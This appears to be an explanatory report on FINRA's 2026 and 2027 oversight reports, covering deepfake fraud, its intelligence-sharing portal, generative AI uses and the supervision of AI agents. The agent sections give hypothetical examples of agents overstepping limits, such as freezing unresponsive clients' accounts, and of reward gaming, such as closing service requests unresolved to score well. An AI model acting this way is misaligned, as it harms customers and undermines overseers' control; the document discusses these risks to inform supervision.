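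In the 2026 box, FINRA describes deepfake selfies and voice clones, and suggests phone calls, likeness checks or multi-factor authentication when a login or transaction looks odd. A phone call helps much less if the firm accepts an incoming call or dials a recently changed number than if it dials a number it has had on file for years. FINRA does not make this distinction, although it suggests limiting outgoing transfers when contact details have just changed. InvestmentNews' *SEC will prioritize AI scams and spoofing in 2027 examinations* (2026) warns investment advisers more bluntly that voice confirmation of wire requests may no longer be enough.

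### The Financial Intelligence Fusion Center

In its 2026 report, FINRA advises firms that catch a fraudulent application to look for similar accounts opened at about the same time. But a firm can search only its own records, and a fraudster with an AI-generated identity can apply to many brokers. In 2025, FINRA suggested that firms report fake identities and suspicious internet addresses to outside bodies such as the National Cyber-Forensics and Training Alliance, and it has since built its own channel for sharing this information.

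FINRA announced the launch of the Financial Intelligence Fusion Center on 31 March 2026, after a pilot that began in 2025, according to Orrick's *FINRA launches financial fraud and cybersecurity intelligence-sharing hub* (2026). Through this secure portal, FINRA and its member firms exchange information about threats and coordinate their responses. David Ring of FINRA said it grew out of discussions within FINRA Forward about what firms needed to deal with cyber and fraud threats. The shared material includes technical indicators of cyber incidents and fraud schemes, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA launches threat-sharing portal for cyber and fraud intelligence* (2026).

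An indicator's usefulness against AI-enabled attacks depends on what it identifies. A fingerprint of one malicious file stops being useful once the malware changes form, but the address of a phishing site or the bank account that receives stolen money stays useful for as long as the criminals keep using it, regardless of how they wrote the phishing email.

FINRA's *FIFC Reaches 1,000 Users* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 firms, nearly a third of the membership, had enrolled in the FIFC by 12 August. The 2027 report puts the number above 1,300 by November, which would be roughly two in five firms. Enrolment is free and voluntary, and a firm can receive intelligence without sharing any. That makes it easy for small firms to join, but the enrolment figures do not show how many members report what they see.

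## What do the 2026 and 2027 reports say about generative AI and AI agents?

The generative AI topic in the 2026 report, "GenAI: Continuing and Emerging Trends", is five pages long. One page covers AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user on their own. In the 2027 report, FINRA made more specific suggestions about agents and published a figure for how many firms use generative AI.

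### Fourteen uses

FINRA sorts firms' most common uses of generative AI into fourteen categories. It says it is sharing the list so that firms and regulators can use the same terms. FINRA does not group the categories, but they cover roughly four kinds of work:

- processing existing material: summarisation and information extraction, sentiment analysis (judging the tone of a text), translation, classification, and data transformation (putting unstructured data into a standard format);
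- producing new material: drafting, coding, and synthetic data generation (creating artificial data that resemble real data);
- answering questions and analysing: chatbots and question answering, database queries in ordinary language, pattern recognition, and financial modelling and simulation;
- acting on the results: personalised recommendations, and workflow automation, which includes agents.

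The most common use is summarisation and information extraction. FINRA says that firms have started with tools that save time, especially in internal processes and in finding information. This is consistent with what it said a year earlier, that firms were proceeding cautiously. FINRA gives no figures for any category, and the categories overlap. For example, a tool that summarises a client meeting and drafts a follow-up email fits at least two of them.

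The category can help a compliance officer decide which rules to check. Regulation Best Interest can apply to personalised recommendations for retail customers, for example, while the main concerns with a tool that converts scanned forms into a spreadsheet are accuracy and customer data.

### Governance, testing and monitoring

FINRA presents its advice as points that firms "may want to consider". On governance, it suggests a formal process for reviewing and approving uses of generative AI, involving both business and technology experts. Either group alone is likely to miss something. For example, an engineer may know that a model often misreads tables but not that the firm plans to use it on fee schedules.

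FINRA suggests testing a model's privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy, but it does not say how well the model should perform. It also asks firms to consider bias, which it defines as skewed or incorrect output caused by a model's design or by limited or inaccurate data, including outdated training data. For example, a model trained before the SEC approved the higher gift limit in February 2026 may still give employees the old limit of $100.

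FINRA's most concrete advice is on monitoring. It suggests that firms store logs of prompts and outputs, track which version of a model they used and when, and have people review the outputs, with regular checks for errors or bias. Suppose a client complains in June about a wrong fee in a letter that a model drafted in March. The firm can check the log to see what the employee asked for and what the model wrote, and the version record to see whether the vendor has since replaced the model. If it has, a test in June may not reproduce the mistake. Human review could have caught the error before the letter went out.

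Law firms saw the new topic as a sign that FINRA expects more. Baker Donelson's *FINRA's GenAI Playbook* calls it "a notable escalation" in FINRA's attention to the technology, and Goodwin (2026) reads the report as a signal of where FINRA will direct its resources in the next round of examinations. Debevoise recommends that firms consider training staff and giving them approved tools, which would reduce unsupervised use.

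DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025) is less clear about how much a firm has to do. It reports that FINRA expects firms to modify their written supervisory procedures "to the extent necessary" as their use of technology changes, which leaves each firm to judge what is necessary.

Another open question is which prompt and output logs a firm must keep under the SEC's record-keeping rule. FINRA recommends these logs for accountability and troubleshooting, but its generative AI topic does not specify which ones the rule covers. A firm that deletes its logs after ninety days because it no longer needs them for troubleshooting might be deleting required records. InvestmentNews' *What wealth firms should take away from FINRA's new Gen AI focus* (2025), an article featuring the securities lawyer Valerie Mirko, includes business-record obligations among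 the matters firms need to clarify.

### Did examiners find that controls were lagging?

PYMNTS's *FINRA Flags Gaps in Oversight as Gen AI Expands Across Financial Operations* reported that firms' use of generative AI was outpacing their controls, "based on examination findings" in the 2026 report. According to PYMNTS, some firms could not explain which models they were using, examiners saw gaps in version control, and many deployments lacked formal risk assessments or clear ownership.

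FINRA's *GenAI*, the web version of its generative AI topic, has headings for regulatory obligations, firms' uses, trends and current practices, agents, and further resources, but none for findings or effective practices. FINRA attributes its account of the trends to a survey of firms and contact with other regulators, and does not mention examinations there.

The report's effective practices on generative AI appear under other topics, such as vendors and communications with the public. Under books and records, FINRA found that some firms did not check whether vendors could meet record-keeping requirements. This resembles one of PYMNTS's claims, but FINRA does not connect the finding with AI.

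Many of the failings in the PYMNTS article look like FINRA's suggestions reworded as findings. For example, FINRA suggests that firms track model versions and set up a formal review process, and PYMNTS reports that firms had done neither. PYMNTS may have treated the advice as evidence that firms were not following it. Some firms probably do have these weaknesses, but the article is not enough evidence for a compliance officer to tell her board that FINRA has already faulted other firms for them.

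The lack of findings is also not evidence that firms' controls are good, because FINRA may have examined too few AI tools by late 2025 to report a pattern.

### What FINRA means by an AI agent

FINRA defines AI agents as systems or programs that can autonomously perform and complete tasks on a user's behalf. An agent can plan, make decisions and take action towards a goal "without predefined rules or logic programming". Older automation, such as a script that emails statements to clients on the first of each month, follows steps that a programmer wrote. An agent told to make sure every client has a statement works out the steps itself, which might include searching for a new address when an email bounces.

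The definition makes more sense if it covers systems whose steps nobody has set in advance, even if the firm has set some limits. Read literally, it would exclude any agent to which a firm gave fixed rules, yet FINRA recommends that firms consider such limits.

FINRA lists seven risks of AI agents. The autonomy risk, that agents may act without a person validating or approving what they do, nearly restates the definition of an agent. Under scope and authority, FINRA warns that an agent may go beyond what the user intended or was entitled to do. For instance, an agent asked to chase missing client documents might freeze the accounts of clients who don't reply.

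Agents can be hard to audit because they may reach a result through many steps that are difficult to trace or explain. A broker-dealer may have to reconstruct a decision months later for a customer or an examiner. An agent working with sensitive data may also unintentionally store, explore, disclose or misuse it. For example, an agent looking for a phone number could easily read a client's whole file.

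FINRA also warns that general-purpose agents may lack the knowledge needed for complex, industry-specific tasks. An agent that writes good emails may not know that some shares have resale restrictions.

The entry on rewards concerns reward functions, which developers can use in reinforcement learning to score a model's behaviour so that it learns to do whatever scores well. If the score is a poor measure of what the firm wants, the agent may score well while harming customers. For example, an agent rewarded for closing service requests quickly could learn to close them unresolved. Most broker-dealers that buy an agent will not have designed its reward function and may be unable to inspect it, so they would have to look for this problem in the agent's behaviour.

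In the last entry, FINRA notes that bias, hallucinations and privacy problems also affect agents. It presents all seven entries as possibilities and describes no incident at a member firm.

It then suggests that supervision may need to be specific to the type and scope of each agent, and offers four questions:

- how to monitor the agent's access to systems and its handling of data;
- where to have a human in the loop;
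- how to track the agent's actions and decisions;
- how to set guardrails that limit or restrict what it does.

These questions cover control, data and auditability fairly directly, but not an agent's lack of industry knowledge or a badly designed reward. A firm is more likely to discover those two problems by testing the agent on realistic cases before using it.

### The January 2026 post

In a follow-up post in January 2026, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, Greg Ruppert, wrote that FINRA staff had spoken to numerous firms about agents and that agents were moving from discussion into "early practical deployment". He repeated the seven risks and added that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes.

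The main addition was a list of six types of agent that the industry was beginning to explore. Conversational agents answer questions and carry out tasks using several systems. Software development agents write, test and debug code. Fraud detection agents run routine checks and escalate suspicious cases. Surveillance agents look for signs of market manipulation, insider trading and other prohibited practices. Process automation agents run business workflows across several systems. Trade execution agents analyse the market, generate strategies and carry out transactions, with varying levels of human oversight.

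A coding agent's mistake may be harmless if an engineer reviews the code before the firm uses it, but a mistaken trade by a trading agent may be impossible to undo. Ruppert did not rank the types of agent by risk or say how many firms used each one.

He asked firms for feedback on their agents and encouraged them to contact FINRA as their plans developed, saying the dialogue would "inform future guidance". InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* linked the post to a change in risk as firms move from pilots to everyday use. The post has the same kind of disclaimer as the annual report.

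### A quarter of firms

According to Almazora, the 2027 report states that 25 per cent of member firms have reported using generative AI, double the previous year's share. FINRA's enrolment figures for its fraud intelligence portal imply that it has a little over 3,000 member firms, so a quarter is roughly 800.

The figure counts firms that told FINRA they use generative AI, and the number that actually use it may differ. Almazora does not explain whether FINRA asked every firm, or whether a firm counts if its only generative AI is a feature in a vendor's software. FINRA's *Cook on GenAI* (2025) mentions regular risk monitoring outreach, industry roundtables and discussions with advisory committees as ways FINRA learns about firms' use. If FINRA asked more firms or asked more precise questions in 2026, better reporting could explain part of the doubling.

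The true share is probably higher than 25 per cent, because some firms will not have noticed AI features in products they already had. The figure is also a poor measure of how much firms use the technology. If FINRA counted firms, a five-person firm with one chatbot subscription would count the same as a national brokerage with thousands of users. FINRA has published a clearer measure for its own staff, about 40 per cent of whom were using FILLIP, its internal chat tool, each week in October 2025.

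### Agents in the 2027 report

Almazora reports that FINRA singled out agents as an emerging risk in the 2027 report because they can go beyond their intended scope and compound hallucinated errors. The 2027 report describes the danger of compounding more clearly than the 2026 report, which listed hallucinations only as a general risk that also applies to agents.

An agent is more likely to make a mistake on a task with more steps. If it gets each step right 98 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, it will complete ten steps without an error about 82 per cent of the time (0.98^10). In practice the steps are not independent, because each one uses the results of earlier ones. A later check may catch an error, but the agent may also use an invented fact in later steps.

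FINRA's suggested controls include narrow access to systems, detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. It also suggests that agents have no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts. This last suggestion is hard to reconcile with the trade execution agents in Ruppert's list, which need access to a trading system. A firm that uses such an agent would have to depart from the suggestion or have a person place the trades.

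Almazora calls the controls "practices" and "safeguards" that FINRA suggested, but doesn't specify whether FINRA classed them as effective practices or as considerations. The classification affects how much weight the controls carry. If they are effective practices, other firms already use them, so a firm will have a weaker argument that they are impractical.

### A hypothetical case: an agent that prepares account transfers

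Suppose a broker-dealer uses an AI agent to help clients move their accounts from other firms. The client uploads a statement from the old broker. The agent extracts the account number, account type and holdings, and checks the client's details against the broker-dealer's records. It then fills in a transfer form and writes a short note for the employee handling the case.

| Subject | Question in the 2026 report | Control reported from the 2027 report | What the firm might do |
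|---|---|---|---|
| Access | How to monitor access and data handling | Narrow system access | Let the agent read only the uploaded statement and that client's record |
| Limits | How to set guardrails | No reach into trading, payment or account-change systems | Let the agent save a draft, which an employee submits |
| Tracking | How to track actions and decisions | Detailed activity logs | Record each document read, each field filled in and the source of each entry |
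| Human review | Where to have a human in the loop | No separate control reported | Have an employee check every draft against the statement |
| Shutdown | No separate question | Clear shutdown authority | Name a manager and a deputy who can switch the agent off |

The limits on the agent changed most between the two reports. Under the 2026 questions, the firm could have let the agent submit transfers and had an employee check a sample every week. That would have been a risky answer to the question of where to include human review, but FINRA had not suggested a stricter one. It would not fit the 2027 suggestion, because an agent that submits transfers has access to a system that changes accounts.

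Shutdown authority is a useful addition because an employee who notices the agent filling in forms wrongly may not otherwise know whether she is allowed to stop it. The firm should also decide in advance who will finish any drafts the agent leaves incomplete.

An error can get through even with all these controls. For example, the agent might misread a statement for a retirement account as one for an ordinary taxable account. It would then fill in the form for a taxable account at the new firm and write in its note that the client wants one. Because the form and the note match, an employee who compares only those two will approve the transfer, and the client may face an unexpected tax bill. The employee has to check the original statement, and the log should make it easy to find the line that the agent misread.

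If the agent has no access to the transfer system, an employee can catch the mistake, but only if they have time to look. An employee who approves two hundred drafts a day will probably stop opening the statements, and the agent's drafts will then determine which transfers go through, even though the agent can't make transfers itself.
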